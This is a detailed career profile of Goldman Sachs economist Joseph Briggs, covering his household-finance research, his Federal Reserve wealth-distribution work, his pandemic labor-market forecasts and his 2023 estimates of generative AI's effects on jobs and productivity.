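# Joseph Briggs: career as an economist at Goldman Sachs

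## Education, academic research and the Federal Reserve, to 2019

Joseph Briggs is an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, where he helps lead the team that covers the world economy. He is the main author of the bank's estimates of how artificial intelligence will affect growth and jobs, the work for which journalists and investors mostly cite him. Before joining Goldman, he was a research economist who studied how households save and invest and then, at the Federal Reserve, who owns American wealth.

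Briggs works in Global Investment Research, the Goldman Sachs division that writes economic and market research for clients such as pension funds and asset managers. Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, heads the division, according to the Goldman Sachs profile *Jan Hatzius*. The bank pays the economists and recovers the cost from clients, some of whom pay for research separately while others get it along with trading and other services. An academic economist picks a question, can spend years on it and has to satisfy a journal's referees. The Federal Reserve Board also expects its economists to publish in peer-reviewed journals, as well as to supply policy analysis to the governors and the committee that sets interest rates. A bank economist writes for investors, often within hours of new data, and no outside referee reads the forecast first. The bank also does business in the markets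 its economists write about.

### From mathematics to household finance

Briggs earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics at North Carolina State University, then an MA and a PhD in economics at New York University, according to Marietta College, an Ohio college where he spoke about generative AI in February 2024. The college gave no years for the degrees. RePEc Genealogy, a volunteer-edited register of economists and their advisers, dates the doctorate to 2016 and lists two advisers, Andrew Caplin and David Cesarini. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry for Joseph S. Briggs lists only Caplin and includes the dissertation's title.

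That dissertation, *Essays in Household Finance* (2016), has three chapters and 167 pages. Two chapters use Swedish lottery winners to study how money affects people's willingness to take financial risks. The third examines how the prospect of bad health affects saving in old age. These topics roughly match the research of his two advisers. Cesarini later published the lottery research with Briggs, and Caplin coauthored a series of papers about older Americans.

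Those papers came out of the Vanguard Research Initiative, where Briggs worked as an economist. The initiative is a panel of about 9,000 clients of the investment company Vanguard who agreed to answer long online surveys. All were at least 55 and had at least $10,000 in their accounts. A grant from the National Institute on Aging paid for much of the research, and Vanguard supported the data collection. Briggs was involved while still a student. His IDEAS publication list, *Joseph S. Briggs*, includes a 2014 conference paper with Caplin, John Ameriks of Vanguard, Matthew Shapiro of the University of Michigan and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford. He also taught at New York University and Johns Hopkins, though neither Marietta College nor his Aspen Ideas speaker biography, *Joseph Briggs*, gives dates or courses.

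Nobody seems to have published the date Briggs joined the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. In April 2015 he was still at New York University, according to *Long-term Care Insurance, Annuities, and the Under-Insurance Puzzle* (Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues, 2015). The *Joseph Briggs* page on Causal Claims, a third-party index of economics papers, connects him with the Fed through a 2016 working paper, but this is weak evidence. He was certainly there by November 2017, when he presented the lottery research under the Fed's name. The best guess is that he started around the time of his doctorate.

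Most of Briggs's academic work is in three journal articles, two published in 2020 and one in 2021, after he had left for Goldman in 2019. Working-paper versions of two of the articles date back to 2015, and of the third to 2017. Both 2020 articles still list the Federal Reserve as his affiliation.

### Swedish lottery winners and the stock market

Rich households own more stock than poor ones, but this doesn't show what a poor household would do if it came into money, because whatever made some people rich may also have made them investors. The answer also matters for theories that explain the high average return on stocks partly by the number of people who stay out of the market. A clean test would be to give large sums to random households and observe what they do, and lotteries come close to this.

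Briggs and Cesarini ran that test in Sweden with Erik Lindqvist of the Stockholm School of Economics and Robert Östling of Stockholm University, and described it in *Windfall Gains and Financial Risk Taking* (2017). They had records of more than 300,000 winners who received about $500 million in total from a subscription lottery run by the Social Democratic party, savings accounts that paid prizes, and a scratch-card game with a television show. They matched the winners to the tax authorities' year-end records of stocks, funds, bonds, bank accounts and debts. Sweden collected these records for its whole population from 1999 to 2007 to levy a wealth tax, and they cover about 86 percent of all wealth.

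A lottery is random only among people with the same chance of winning, and someone who buys more tickets has a better one. The economists therefore used the rules of each lottery to sort players into cells within which luck alone decided the prize, and compared people only within a cell. In simplified form, they estimated

outcome = β × prize + earlier characteristics + cell effect + error

separately for each year after the draw, with the prize in units of one million kronor, or about $150,000. Within a cell, β is the effect of the money itself. As a check, they tested whether age, income, education and the like could predict who won. Without the cells these characteristics predicted prizes strongly, and within them they did not.

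In *Windfall gains and stock market participation*, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues (2021) found that a windfall of $150,000 raised the chance of owning stock by 12 percentage points among people who had owned none before. It had no discernible effect on whether existing owners stayed in the market. Even among non-owners who won more than $300,000, most stayed out.

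This effect is small by the standards of economic theory. When Briggs and colleagues put the same prizes into a standard life-cycle model, which calculates how a forward-looking household would save and invest until death, it predicted a rise of about 25 points. They also estimated that a household with $300,000 would give up the equivalent of roughly $7,000 a year by staying out of the market. The usual explanation for staying out is that entering has a cost, including the time it takes to learn how. But in the 2017 version of the work, the typical entry cost had to be around $300,000 for the model to match the data, which is hard to believe. In the published article, the model still predicted too many new investors even when entry costs were as high as $31,000.

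The article points instead to pessimism about stock returns. Some of the 2017 results fit that explanation. The windfall raised stock ownership by 22 percentage points among winners with higher education and by 7 among those with only primary schooling. The increase was 14 points when the market had risen the year before and 5 when it had fallen, although this second difference is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The sample is large, but most prizes were tiny, and only 376 prizes in the years covered by the wealth records were worth more than $150,000.

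In the second chapter of his dissertation, Briggs studied how lottery prizes affected people who already owned stock. A $150,000 prize lowered the share of risky assets in their portfolios by 9 percentage points. Briggs and his coauthors attributed the drop to the role of future salary, which works somewhat like a safe asset. A person with a steady job and modest savings can therefore reasonably keep most of those savings in stocks. A lottery prize increases the savings but not the salary, so the sensible share of stocks falls even if the person's taste for risk hasn't changed. *Financial Windfalls, Portfolio Allocations, and Risk Preferences*, a later working paper by Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues, again found a negative effect, of 5 percentage points for a $100,000 windfall.

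### Why retirees keep their savings

In the simplest theory of saving, people build up wealth while they work and spend it in retirement. But many older Americans spend little of it, perhaps because they want to leave money to their children or fear the cost of long-term care, meaning help with things like bathing, dressing and eating. Around a third to a half of older Americans will spend time in a nursing home. In *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020, Ameriks, Briggs, Caplin, Shapiro and Tonetti used figures showing that a private room averaged $92,000 a year.

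Bank balances alone can't be used to tell whether people are saving for care or for their heirs, because the heirs inherit whatever isn't spent on care. The team therefore asked 1,241 single members of the Vanguard panel to make choices that separate the two motives. In one scenario, the respondent is 80, has $100,000 for the coming year and faces a 25 percent chance of needing care. Each dollar put into one plan pays $4 if care is needed and nothing otherwise, while each dollar in the other plan pays $1 if care isn't needed. Most people put $30,000 to $50,000 into the care plan, which would give them $120,000 to $200,000 to spend if they needed care. In another scenario, respondents had one year to live, needed care throughout, and divided a sum between their own spending and a bequest. Many kept nearly all of it for care when the sum was $100,000, and many left no bequest even when it was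 $200,000.

The economists then looked for the preferences that would best reproduce both these answers and the panel's actual wealth at different ages. In their model, a person who needs care and spends c on it gets satisfaction equal to

θ^(−γ) × (c + κ)^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

where γ measures dislike of risk. A negative κ means that the first dollars are a bare necessity, and a θ below 1 makes each further dollar more valuable than it would be in good health. The estimates were about −$37,000 for κ and 0.67 for θ. People in need of care, in other words, regard about $37,000 a year as a floor and place a high value on spending above it. Bequests follow the same formula with different numbers, and come out as a luxury.

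At any given level of spending, then, an extra dollar is worth more for care than as an inheritance. But many people never need care, and when Ameriks and colleagues simulated whole lifetimes, with realistic odds of illness and death and with government care as a fallback, the two motives for saving were "roughly coequal".

These findings are only as reliable as people's answers about situations they have never been in. The team tested whether respondents understood the scenarios, and most did. A harder objection is that few Americans buy long-term-care insurance, and economists who base their estimates on that fact have found a strong desire to leave bequests and a weaker desire to spend on care. Ameriks and colleagues reply that the policies on sale are poor, so declining to buy one is weak evidence of how much people want good care. The panel is also much better off than the country as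 a whole, with median financial wealth of about $528,000 among the singles in this study. The model still predicted saving patterns reasonably well in the Health and Retirement Study, a national survey of older Americans.

### Whether retirees would go back to work

The third article, *Older Americans Would Work Longer if Jobs Were Flexible* (Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues, 2020), appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, with Minjoon Lee of Carleton University as a sixth author. It used the same panel and the same kind of question to study work. Governments with aging populations want people to retire later, but whether that can happen depends on why people stop working. They may be unwilling to continue, or employers may not offer jobs they would take. Employment records show who left work but not the offers they never received, so the study asked about hypothetical job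 offers.

They drew on 2,772 people who completed a survey in October 2015. Those without a job got a hypothetical offer modeled on the last one they had held, with the same occupation, pay and hours. They could accept or refuse, and then named the lowest pay at which they would say yes. A second version let them choose their own hours at the same hourly wage. (Flexibility here means control over how much one works, and has nothing to do with working from home or choosing which days to come in.)

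About 40 percent would take their old job back as it was. If they could choose their hours, about 60 percent would return, and a fifth would accept an hourly pay cut of more than 20 percent. Few wanted very short hours, and the typical person who accepted a flexible job asked for hours only about 10 percent shorter. Among people who had gone straight from their main career into retirement, only 11 percent had ever looked for another job, yet about a third would have taken their old one back. Counting job seekers would miss nearly all of these people.

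The respondents' work histories are consistent with their stated preferences. Among those who took another job after their main career, 24 percent had been able to vary their hours in the old job and 54 percent could in the new one. Ameriks and colleagues conclude that employers' reluctance to offer such work, probably because part-time schedules are unprofitable, explains much of why Americans tend to go directly from full-time work to none. They acknowledge having no direct evidence from employers and infer this reluctance from what workers said they wanted. The respondents were also healthier, wealthier and better educated than other people their age, and most had held jobs that required little physical strength. The 60 percent figure is therefore unlikely to hold for people who retired from physically demanding jobs such as roofing.

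### The Distributional Financial Accounts

At the Federal Reserve, Briggs was a senior economist who briefed the governors on economic and financial developments. His largest project there was the Distributional Financial Accounts, quarterly statistics that show how much of America's household wealth belongs to the rich, the middle and the poor.

The Fed already had two sources on the subject. The Financial Accounts report households' assets and debts every quarter, but only as national totals. The Survey of Consumer Finances covers individual households in detail, including very wealthy ones, but only every three years. In *The Distributional Financial Accounts* (2019), Batty, Briggs and colleagues explained how to combine the two in three steps.

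First, the team made the survey comparable with the national balance sheet. Houses and mortgages needed little adjustment. Traditional pensions needed a lot, because the survey doesn't record what a promised pension is worth. The team calculated a present value for people who already drew a pension or expected one from an old job, and divided the rest of the national total among current workers according to wage, age and years in the plan. For unincorporated businesses, Batty, Bricker and colleagues (2020) noted in *The Distributional Financial Accounts of the United States* that owners' estimates of market value came to about 150 percent of the national figure, while values based on original cost came to about 70 percent, so they used the average of the two. The survey also leaves out the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans for privacy reasons, and the team reweighted the data to allow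 for them. After these adjustments, total household assets in 2019 came to $123 trillion in one source and $125 trillion in the other.

The second step fills in the quarters between surveys. For four groups (the top 1 percent by wealth, the next 9, the next 40 and the bottom half), the economists estimated how each kind of asset and debt had moved with quarterly data such as the national totals, share prices, house prices and interest rates. They used those relationships to estimate each group's holdings in quarters without a survey, then adjusted the whole series so that it matched every survey exactly. The same method produces forecasts for quarters after the latest survey.

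The third step is to multiply these estimated proportions by the national totals. If the top 1 percent are estimated to own half of all directly held shares in a quarter, the accounts assign them half of the value recorded for those shares on the national balance sheet. Doing this for every line and adding up the results gives each group's wealth, and the sum across groups always matches the official totals. The results are published about eleven weeks after the quarter ends.

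Batty and colleagues tested the second step, where errors are most likely, by leaving out one survey at a time. The estimated share of the top 1 percent changed by at most about 1.5 percentage points. Errors for the bottom half were similar or smaller, but they matter more because that group owns so little. In the test for 2007, its share was 1.0 percent in one version and 1.9 percent in the other.

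By these accounts, the richest tenth of households held nearly 70 percent of wealth in 2020, up from 60 percent in 1989. The top 1 percent's share rose from 23.6 to 31 percent. Households between the median and the top tenth accounted for most of the loss in the bottom 90 percent's share. The growing concentration of business ownership, including stock, was the main cause of the change.

Briggs's exact contribution to this work is hard to determine. Marietta College and Aspen Ideas both credit him with leading the construction of the accounts, in wording so similar that it probably came from a single biography. The Fed's own publications do not name a leader. *Introducing the Distributional Financial Accounts of the United States* (Batty, Bricker and colleagues, 2019) lists twelve authors in alphabetical order, and the 2020 paper thanks Marco Cagetti, Karen Pence and Paul Smith for guidance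 and supervision. Briggs is an author of all three papers on the accounts, so it is plausible that he played a central role within a large, supervised team.

He moved to Goldman Sachs in 2019, though no source gives the exact month. His EconPapers profile, *Details about Joseph S. Briggs*, still listed him at the Fed when he last updated it that May. He continued his research on wealth for a while. Bricker, Briggs and colleagues (2022) found in *The Business Cycle Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution* that most of the fluctuation in wealth shares over the business cycle comes from differences in households' exposure to changes in asset prices. By then his listed affiliation was Goldman Sachs.

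## The US economics team at Goldman Sachs, 2019 to 2022

According to Marietta College, Briggs spent his first three years at Goldman on the US economics team, which forecasts the American economy. Within months of his arrival, more than 20 million Americans had lost their jobs in the pandemic, and the labor market became his main subject.

Jan Hatzius led the team's work and took over the research division in 2020, according to Goldman Sachs. David Mericle joined the bank in 2012 and became a managing director in 2017. His biography, Goldman Sachs' *David A Mericle* (2024), gives his title as chief US economist but not the year he took it. The team was small. Briggs's name is not on its forecast for 2020, which Hatzius, Phillips and Mericle (2019) published with five colleagues that November, so he had either not arrived or was still too new to be credited. The eight economists expected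 unemployment to fall to 3¼ percent by the end of 2020, but it was nearly 15 percent in April of that year.

The team seems to have divided the work by subject. Spencer Hill wrote previews of the monthly jobs report, and the economics blog Calculated Risk excerpted one in *Goldman October Payrolls Preview* (2021). Alec Phillips worked from Washington and later wrote with Briggs about student loans. Briggs mostly covered workers and wages, but in December 2021, by then a senior US economist, he also wrote the note that cut the bank's 2022 US growth forecast from 4.2 to 3.8 percent because of the Omicron variant (Oman Observer, *Goldman Sachs cuts US GDP growth forecast for 2022*).

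### Temporary layoffs

Most people who lost their jobs in the spring of 2020 expected to get them back. More than 18 million were on temporary layoff in April, and 9.2 million still were when Briggs wrote that August. According to BloombergQuint's *Goldman Says Almost a Quarter of Temporary Layoffs in U.S. to Be Permanent*, he expected rehiring to continue for the rest of the year but almost a quarter of the remaining layoffs to become permanent. The longer people are away from a job, the less likely their employer is to call them back, and rehiring prospects had already begun to worsen in July. FXStreet's *A quarter of temporary layoffs in US will be permanent* (2020) reported from the same note that some 2 million people could remain unemployed well into 2021.

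Three months later, Wolcott, Ochse and colleagues (2020), in *Temporary Layoffs and Unemployment in the Pandemic*, found little evidence that temporary layoffs were becoming permanent at a higher rate than in the past. That doesn't contradict Briggs, because even an ordinary rate produces many permanent job losses when 9 million people are on layoff. Official figures imply that about 3.5 million unemployed people had permanently lost their jobs by December 2020, up from 1.3 million before the pandemic. This total can't confirm his estimate, because it includes people whose jobs had disappeared outright.

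### The March 2021 forecast

Unemployment was 6.2 percent in March 2021. Fox Business's *Goldman economists see unemployment rate falling to 4.1% by end of 2021* (2021) reported that a group of economists led by Briggs predicted it would fall to 4.1 percent by the end of the year, and possibly to the mid-3s. Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Economists See U.S. Jobs Boom as Virus Curbs Ease* (2021) credited the same note to "Jan Hatzius and colleagues". Journalists often credit the bank's research this way, which makes Briggs's share of the team's work hard to measure.

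The forecast was one of the most optimistic on Wall Street. The Federal Reserve's latest projection for unemployment was 5 percent, and the forecast from a Wall Street Journal survey of 60 economists was 5.3 percent, according to The Balance's *Goldman Says Hiring Boom To Cut Jobless Rate to 4.1%* (2021). Later that month Fed officials lowered their median projection to 4.5 percent, as The Hill's *Fed officials upgrade growth, employment projections* (2021) reported. By then Goldman had lowered its forecast to 4 percent, according to Calculated Risk (2021).

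Briggs and his colleagues expected demand to surge because vaccinations would let businesses reopen, Congress was about to pass a $1.9 trillion stimulus package, and households had savings they hadn't been able to spend. They also expected people to return to the labor force, since most of those who had left still gave the pandemic as their reason. This made their forecast of 4.1 percent unemployment bolder than it looks. The unemployment rate leaves out people who aren't looking for work, so those who start looking again push it up until they find a job. For the rate to fall that far, employers would have to hire many of the returning workers as well as the people already unemployed.

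The note named two obstacles. Companies had invested in automation during the crisis, so some of the unemployed might no longer have the skills employers wanted. Briggs later found that job losses from automation cluster in recessions. Federal jobless benefits could also slow hiring until they expired in September. The team had found that higher benefits went with slower re-employment for people laid off permanently but not for those laid off temporarily, according to The Hill's *Goldman Sachs projects jobless rate falling to 4.1 percent*. The difference makes sense, because people waiting for their old employer to rehire them have less need to search.

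Unemployment was 3.9 percent in December 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2022), slightly lower than Briggs's team had predicted and far lower than the survey's 5.3 percent. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses, where the note had predicted large gains, added 2.6 million jobs during the year. The timing also fits the warning about benefits. Unemployment fell by 1.0 percentage point in the six months to August and by 1.3 points in the next four, after the extra payments ended. But schools also reopened fully that autumn, which made it easier for parents to work.

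The forecast of a quick recovery in labor force participation was wrong. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, rose only from 61.5 percent in February to 61.9 percent in December, about a fifth of the way back to its pre-pandemic level of 63.4 percent.

This failure may have helped the unemployment forecast come true. If participation had made up half the gap, the labor force would have had about 1.4 million more people in December. With no more jobs than there actually were, the unemployment rate would have been about 4.7 percent, and about a million of those people would have had to find work to bring it down to 4.1 percent. They might well have found it, because employers badly needed staff by then.

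### Who had left the labor force

By November 2021 Goldman no longer expected participation to return to its old trend, CNN (2021) reported. Briggs explained why in "Unpacking US worker shortages", a two-page article in *Inflation* (2021), an issue of Goldman Sachs' "Top of Mind" series. There were a record 1.4 job openings for every unemployed person, and wages had grown at an annual rate of 5 to 6 percent in the middle of the year. If that continued, inflation would probably stay above the Fed's target, giving the Fed more reason to raise interest rates.

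Briggs attributed the shortage to several groups of missing workers. Early retirements during the pandemic had taken 1.5 million people out of the labor force. The collapse in immigration had reduced the supply of workers by about 700,000, and a rise in self-employment had left employers with about 800,000 fewer people to hire. Other people stayed home because they feared the virus, had children to look after or could live on their savings for a while. The population was also aging, which would have lowered participation even without the pandemic.

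He also had new evidence on jobless benefits. In the summer of 2021, 25 states had left the federal programs before they expired, which gave economists something close to an experiment. Data on individual workers showed that losing benefits made unemployed people significantly more likely to find a job, but didn't bring people who had left the labor force back into it. Benefits had slowed hiring, a possibility raised in the March note, but ending them would do little to raise participation.

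Briggs expected many of the missing workers to return. Schools had reopened, vaccines and new drugs were making work safer, and most households had saved only enough to put off a job search for a few months. Nearly everyone who had left the labor force still planned to look for work within a year. He was less worried about immigration and self-employment, because both also reduce the demand for employees.

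Briggs thought most of the early retirees would not come back. In his earlier survey research, many retirees had been willing to return to a suitable job, but few had ever looked for one. He expected the gap they left to close slowly, as fewer people retired in the following years. He also expected rising house and share prices to allow some younger people to stay out of the labor force. He predicted that the labor force would still be more than a million workers below its pre-pandemic trend at the end of 2022, and that wages would grow by about 4 percent a year through 2024. He expected the Fed to treat the missing workers as having left by choice or for lasting reasons, and to raise interest rates without waiting for them to return.

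People's statements about their own plans are the weakest evidence here. The March forecast had relied on similar answers, and participation had barely changed since.

Another Goldman note that month estimated that 5 million people had left the labor force, 3.4 million of them over 55. Calculated Risk (2021) disputed this, citing the official survey, in which the labor force was only 3 million smaller than before the pandemic. It calculated that about half of the missing workers were between 25 and 54. There is no evidence that Briggs wrote the Goldman note, but his article gives the same figure of 1.5 million early retirees. If the blog was right, more of the missing workers were at an age when people usually go back to work, and the shortage would ease faster than Goldman thought.

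Briggs's forecast for the end of 2022 was probably a little too gloomy. In April 2023 Mericle said that labor supply had "fully recovered" to its pre-pandemic level, Fortune (2023) reported. However, that level is lower than the trend Briggs had used, which rises as the population grows.

Goldman's economists also had an explanation for why other rich countries had done better. Daan Struyven, who had moved from the US team to the global one, discussed it in a December 2021 newsletter (Goldman Sachs, 2021). European governments had subsidized wages to keep workers on the payroll, while the United States had paid benefits to people who lost their jobs. Both systems replaced income, but the American one broke the link between worker and employer, at least for a time.

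### Student loans and inflation

By August 2022 inflation was the highest in about 40 years, and critics were likely to object that any plan that left people with more money to spend would raise prices further. That month President Biden announced that the government would cancel up to $10,000 of federal student debt for borrowers earning less than $125,000, and up to $20,000 for those who had received Pell Grants, which go to students from poorer families. He also extended the pandemic pause on loan payments from the end of August to the end of December, in what was supposed to be the final extension.

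Briggs and Phillips estimated the plan's effects almost at once. Lodewick (2022) reported in *Big U.S. banks like Goldman Sachs and Bank of America are pretty 'meh'* that the plan would cancel about $400 billion of debt. Borrowers would have more to spend only because their monthly payments would fall, from 0.4 to 0.3 percent of personal income. Briggs and Phillips calculated that this would raise GDP by about 0.1 percent in 2023 and by less in later years, with a similarly small effect on inflation. The restart of payments in January would more than offset the boost to spending.

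In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2022), White House economic adviser Bharat Ramamurti estimated that the government had collected about $6 billion a month before the pause and was still getting about $2 billion a month from people who kept paying voluntarily. By his estimate, a restart would bring in about $48 billion more a year, while forgiveness would cost about $24 billion. He told reporters that Goldman had found the combination "disinflationary". Fox Business' *Biden admin messaging on how $300B student loan handout will impact inflation* (2022) reports that the White House pointed to the analysis by Briggs and Phillips when the outlet asked for comment.

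Critics objected to the comparison because payments had already been due to restart at the end of August, so the administration was taking credit for ending a pause it had just extended. In *Ending the Student Debt Pause in January is a Cost*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimated that the whole package, including the extension and easier repayment terms, would add 0.15 to 0.27 percentage points to inflation. Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, called the plan "reckless" and thought the Fed would have to raise interest rates by a further 0.75 points to offset it, according to Bove's *Ex–Obama adviser blasts Biden's 'reckless' student loan forgiveness* (2022). Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics sided with the White House, and economists at Morgan Stanley and Bank of America also expected little effect on spending in the near term.

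Much of this disagreement was about the baseline. Briggs and Phillips compared 2023 with conditions at the time, when most borrowers were paying nothing, which is the comparison an investor needs to predict consumer spending. The critics compared the plan with what would have happened without it, which is the right way to judge a policy. Goldman's economists agreed with the critics on the direction of that effect, writing that forgiveness by itself would be slightly inflationary. The White House quoted that sentence in *Assessing Debt Relief's Fiscal and Cash Flow Effects* (2022) and acknowledged that it couldn't count the restarted payments as budget savings because its budget already assumed them. It argued that inflation was different because borrowers really would have less to spend than they did during the pause.

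The Supreme Court struck down the forgiveness plan in June 2023, so Briggs and Phillips's estimate for forgiveness was never tested. Payments resumed that October. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2025) compared spending across ZIP codes and found that people in areas with more student debt began to cut back after the June announcement of the restart, and cut back further once payments resumed. This supports what Briggs and Phillips wrote about the restart.

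## Global economics and the first generative AI reports, 2022 to 2024

### The move to the global team

In August 2022 Briggs was still writing about American student loans. By 23 December he had joined the global economics team, and his name is on the collection of charts it published that day, *Top 10 Charts of 2022 (Global Economics Team)*, by Hatzius, Struyven and colleagues (2022). His name is not on *Macro Outlook 2023*, which Hatzius, Struyven and Zhestkova published with Devesh Kodnani on 16 November. He may have moved in the weeks between, but one missing byline is weak evidence. Any date that autumn would fit his biographies, which say he spent three years on the US team.

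Briggs was a managing director, one of the bank's senior ranks, by February 2024, when Marietta College announced his talk there. No source gives the date of his promotion. His slides from November 2023 list him only as "Senior Economist", but he could already have held the higher rank, since the college's notice lists it alongside a similar job title.

Briggs does not seem to have explained publicly how his work on AI began. The closest account is from Hatzius, who recalled in Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *Five-Minute Brief* (2026) that the bank published its paper shortly after ChatGPT's release.

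### Scoring jobs for exposure

That paper, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, came out on 26 March 2023. Its cover lists four authors: Hatzius; Briggs; Kodnani, whose name appeared on the global team's work before Briggs's did; and Giovanni Pierdomenico, an analyst on the team. Only Briggs and Kodnani are named in the title line and at the end of the text, which is the best evidence that they did most of the work.

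They wanted to know how much of today's work generative AI could take over if it "delivers on its promised capabilities". Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, produce text, images or computer code. They started from O*NET, a database that describes the tasks in more than 900 American occupations and sorts those tasks into 39 kinds of activity. After reviewing earlier research, they classified 13 of these as exposed to AI, including scheduling, processing information and keeping records.

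O*NET also rates difficulty on a scale from 1 to 7, and Briggs and Kodnani assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4. Completing tax forms for a small business is a 4. Ruling in court on a complicated motion is a 6, so they left it to people. In simplified form, they then calculated for each occupation

exposure = weight of the tasks AI could do / weight of all essential tasks

where a task's weight depends on its importance and complexity. They assumed that AI could not automate occupations with a lot of physical or outdoor work.

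About two-thirds of American occupations had some exposure to AI, and in most of those AI could do between a quarter and half of the work. Averaged over all workers, exposure was 25 percent. It was highest in office administration (46 percent) and law (44 percent), and low in construction (6 percent) and maintenance (4 percent). A similar calculation for the euro area gave 24 percent. To extend the estimate to the rest of the world, Briggs and his colleagues adjusted for each country's mix of industries and assumed that AI would have no effect on farming in emerging economies. This gave 18 percent of all work worldwide, or the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

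The economists based these estimates on their judgment of written task descriptions and did not test any AI system on the work. When they varied how difficult a task they assumed AI could handle and allowed for robots, estimated exposure in the United States ranged from about 15 to 35 percent. Most of the earlier studies they cited had higher figures, up to 47 percent, partly because some included robotics.

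### From exposure to 15 percent

Briggs and Kodnani extended their analysis from tasks to jobs by assuming "for illustration" that AI would probably replace workers in jobs with at least 50 percent exposure, assist those in jobs with 10 to 49 percent, and leave the rest unaffected. Under these assumptions, AI would replace 7 percent of American workers, assist 63 percent, and have little effect on the other 30 percent.

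The economists then added up the effects on labor productivity, or output per hour worked. Employers save the labor of the people AI replaces. Most of those people find new jobs, which the economists assumed would be only slightly less productive than the old ones. Workers who keep their jobs get more done because they spend some of the time AI saves them on other useful work. The economists estimated that together these effects would raise productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, about doubling its recent pace.

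Most of that gain comes from people who keep their jobs. When Briggs and Kodnani assumed that AI would replace nobody, they still estimated a gain of 1.2 percentage points a year. They based this part of the estimate on studies of companies that had adopted earlier kinds of AI. Most of these studies found that productivity per worker then grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster. They acknowledged that these results were hard to extrapolate to generative AI.

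The estimate also depends heavily on what AI can do. It fell to 0.3 points a year if AI could do only simple tasks, such as skimming a short article for its main point, and rose to 2.9 if AI could analyze the cost of medical care at every American hospital. A slightly more powerful AI raised exposure by only one point, to 26 percent, but raised the productivity gain from 1.5 to 2.4 points. Briggs and Kodnani do not explain this jump. The most likely cause is the 50 percent cutoff, since a small rise in exposure can move a whole occupation from assisted to replaced.

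An extra 1.5 percent a year for ten years compounds to

1.015^10 ≈ 1.161

or about 16 percent. Since the estimate was just under 1.5 points, the total is a little lower, and 1.4 points would give 14.9 percent. Goldman's usual figure is therefore 15 percent. It describes how much higher productivity would be at the end of the ten years than it would have been without AI.

The March report gave more prominence to another figure, a 7 percent rise in annual world GDP, worth almost $7 trillion. This is hard to reconcile with Briggs and Kodnani's estimate that global productivity would gain 1.4 points a year, which compounds to twice as much, and they did not explain the steps in between. In an article on their later work, Goldman Sachs said world GDP could rise by up to 15 percent in the long run, provided that displaced workers found new jobs and companies invested enough to make use of them.

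### Why "exposed" became "lost"

Within days the 300 million figure was in headlines, usually with a different meaning. Silicon Republic's *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts* said that up to 300 million full-time jobs "could be lost". SHRM's *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block?* (2023), a news story for human resources managers, said they "could be eliminated". SiliconANGLE's *Goldman Sachs report says AI could put 300 million jobs at risk* (2023) added a timeframe, describing AI as "automating about 300 million jobs over the next decade". Briggs and Kodnani had given no timeframe for the automation. Their ten-year period applied to the productivity gain, and would start only once about half of businesses had adopted the technology.

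The figure is a sum of parts of jobs. If four people could each hand a quarter of their work to AI, they add one full-time job to the total, even if all four remain employed. The closest thing in the report to a forecast of job losses is the 7 percent of American workers whom AI would replace, most of whom would find other work. (Goldman's later estimates of displacement were 6 to 7 percent, according to Axios' *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (2025), and about 9 percent, according to Market Signal's *Goldman Sachs Exchanges* (2026).)

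The economists made the mistake easier by writing on the first page that AI could "substitute up to one-fourth of current work", which a hurried reader could take to mean a quarter of workers. They also gave no worldwide estimate of job losses to compare with the 300 million. Goldman Sachs did add in its public summary that not all of the automated work would lead to layoffs. The bank has kept using the number, again describing 300 million jobs as "exposed to automation" in a later article on the US labor market.

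### A smaller and later effect on GDP

In March 2023 Briggs and Kodnani thought their estimates too uncertain to include in the bank's regular economic forecasts. They spent much of the rest of the year studying when AI would affect the economy. In a report on investment, they argued that companies would have to spend heavily on equipment, software and training before AI made them more productive. Goldman Sachs summarized their forecast as about $200 billion of AI investment worldwide by 2025, half of it in the United States. In surveys, fewer than a quarter of chief executives expected generative AI to affect their company or reduce its need for labor within three years, but a large majority expected to have adopted it within ten. On that basis, they expected AI to begin to matter for the American economy between 2025 and 2030.

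The bank added AI to its long-term growth forecasts at the end of October. Anstey (2023) reported for Bloomberg that the economists expected AI to raise annual US GDP growth by 0.1 percentage points in 2027 and by 0.4 points in 2034, bringing growth that year to 2.3 percent. In the euro area the effect would start in 2028 and reach 0.3 points by 2034, and China would gain 0.2 points.

The drop from 1.5 points to 0.4 has several causes. Businesses would still be adopting AI in 2034, so its full effect would not have arrived. The bank's existing forecasts already included continued technical progress, much of it from investment in computers and communications. Adding all of AI's contribution would have counted some of that progress twice. Productivity growth also tends to slow as countries develop, so some of the gain from AI would only offset a slowdown elsewhere.

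If the yearly boost rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.4 points, it adds about 2 percent to American GDP by 2034. Briggs later gave a figure of 6.1 percent for the same year, from the same forecast. Both can be right, because the 2 percent is how much Goldman raised its forecast, while the 6.1 percent is roughly how much larger the economy would be than without AI.

Briggs and Kodnani called themselves "relatively cautious" about adoption, but a first measurable effect in 2027 would be fast by historical standards. Their report had found that the productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer each began about 20 years after the invention. Their colleague Elsie Peng later studied the computer in more detail and found, according to Fortune (2026), that measured productivity got worse for four years and stayed flat for another four. The gains became statistically significant only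 in the eighth year, and the boom came 15 years after the PC went on sale. Adoption may be faster this time because people can use generative AI by typing ordinary sentences. Briggs and Kodnani had pointed out in March that ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

### Talks and interviews

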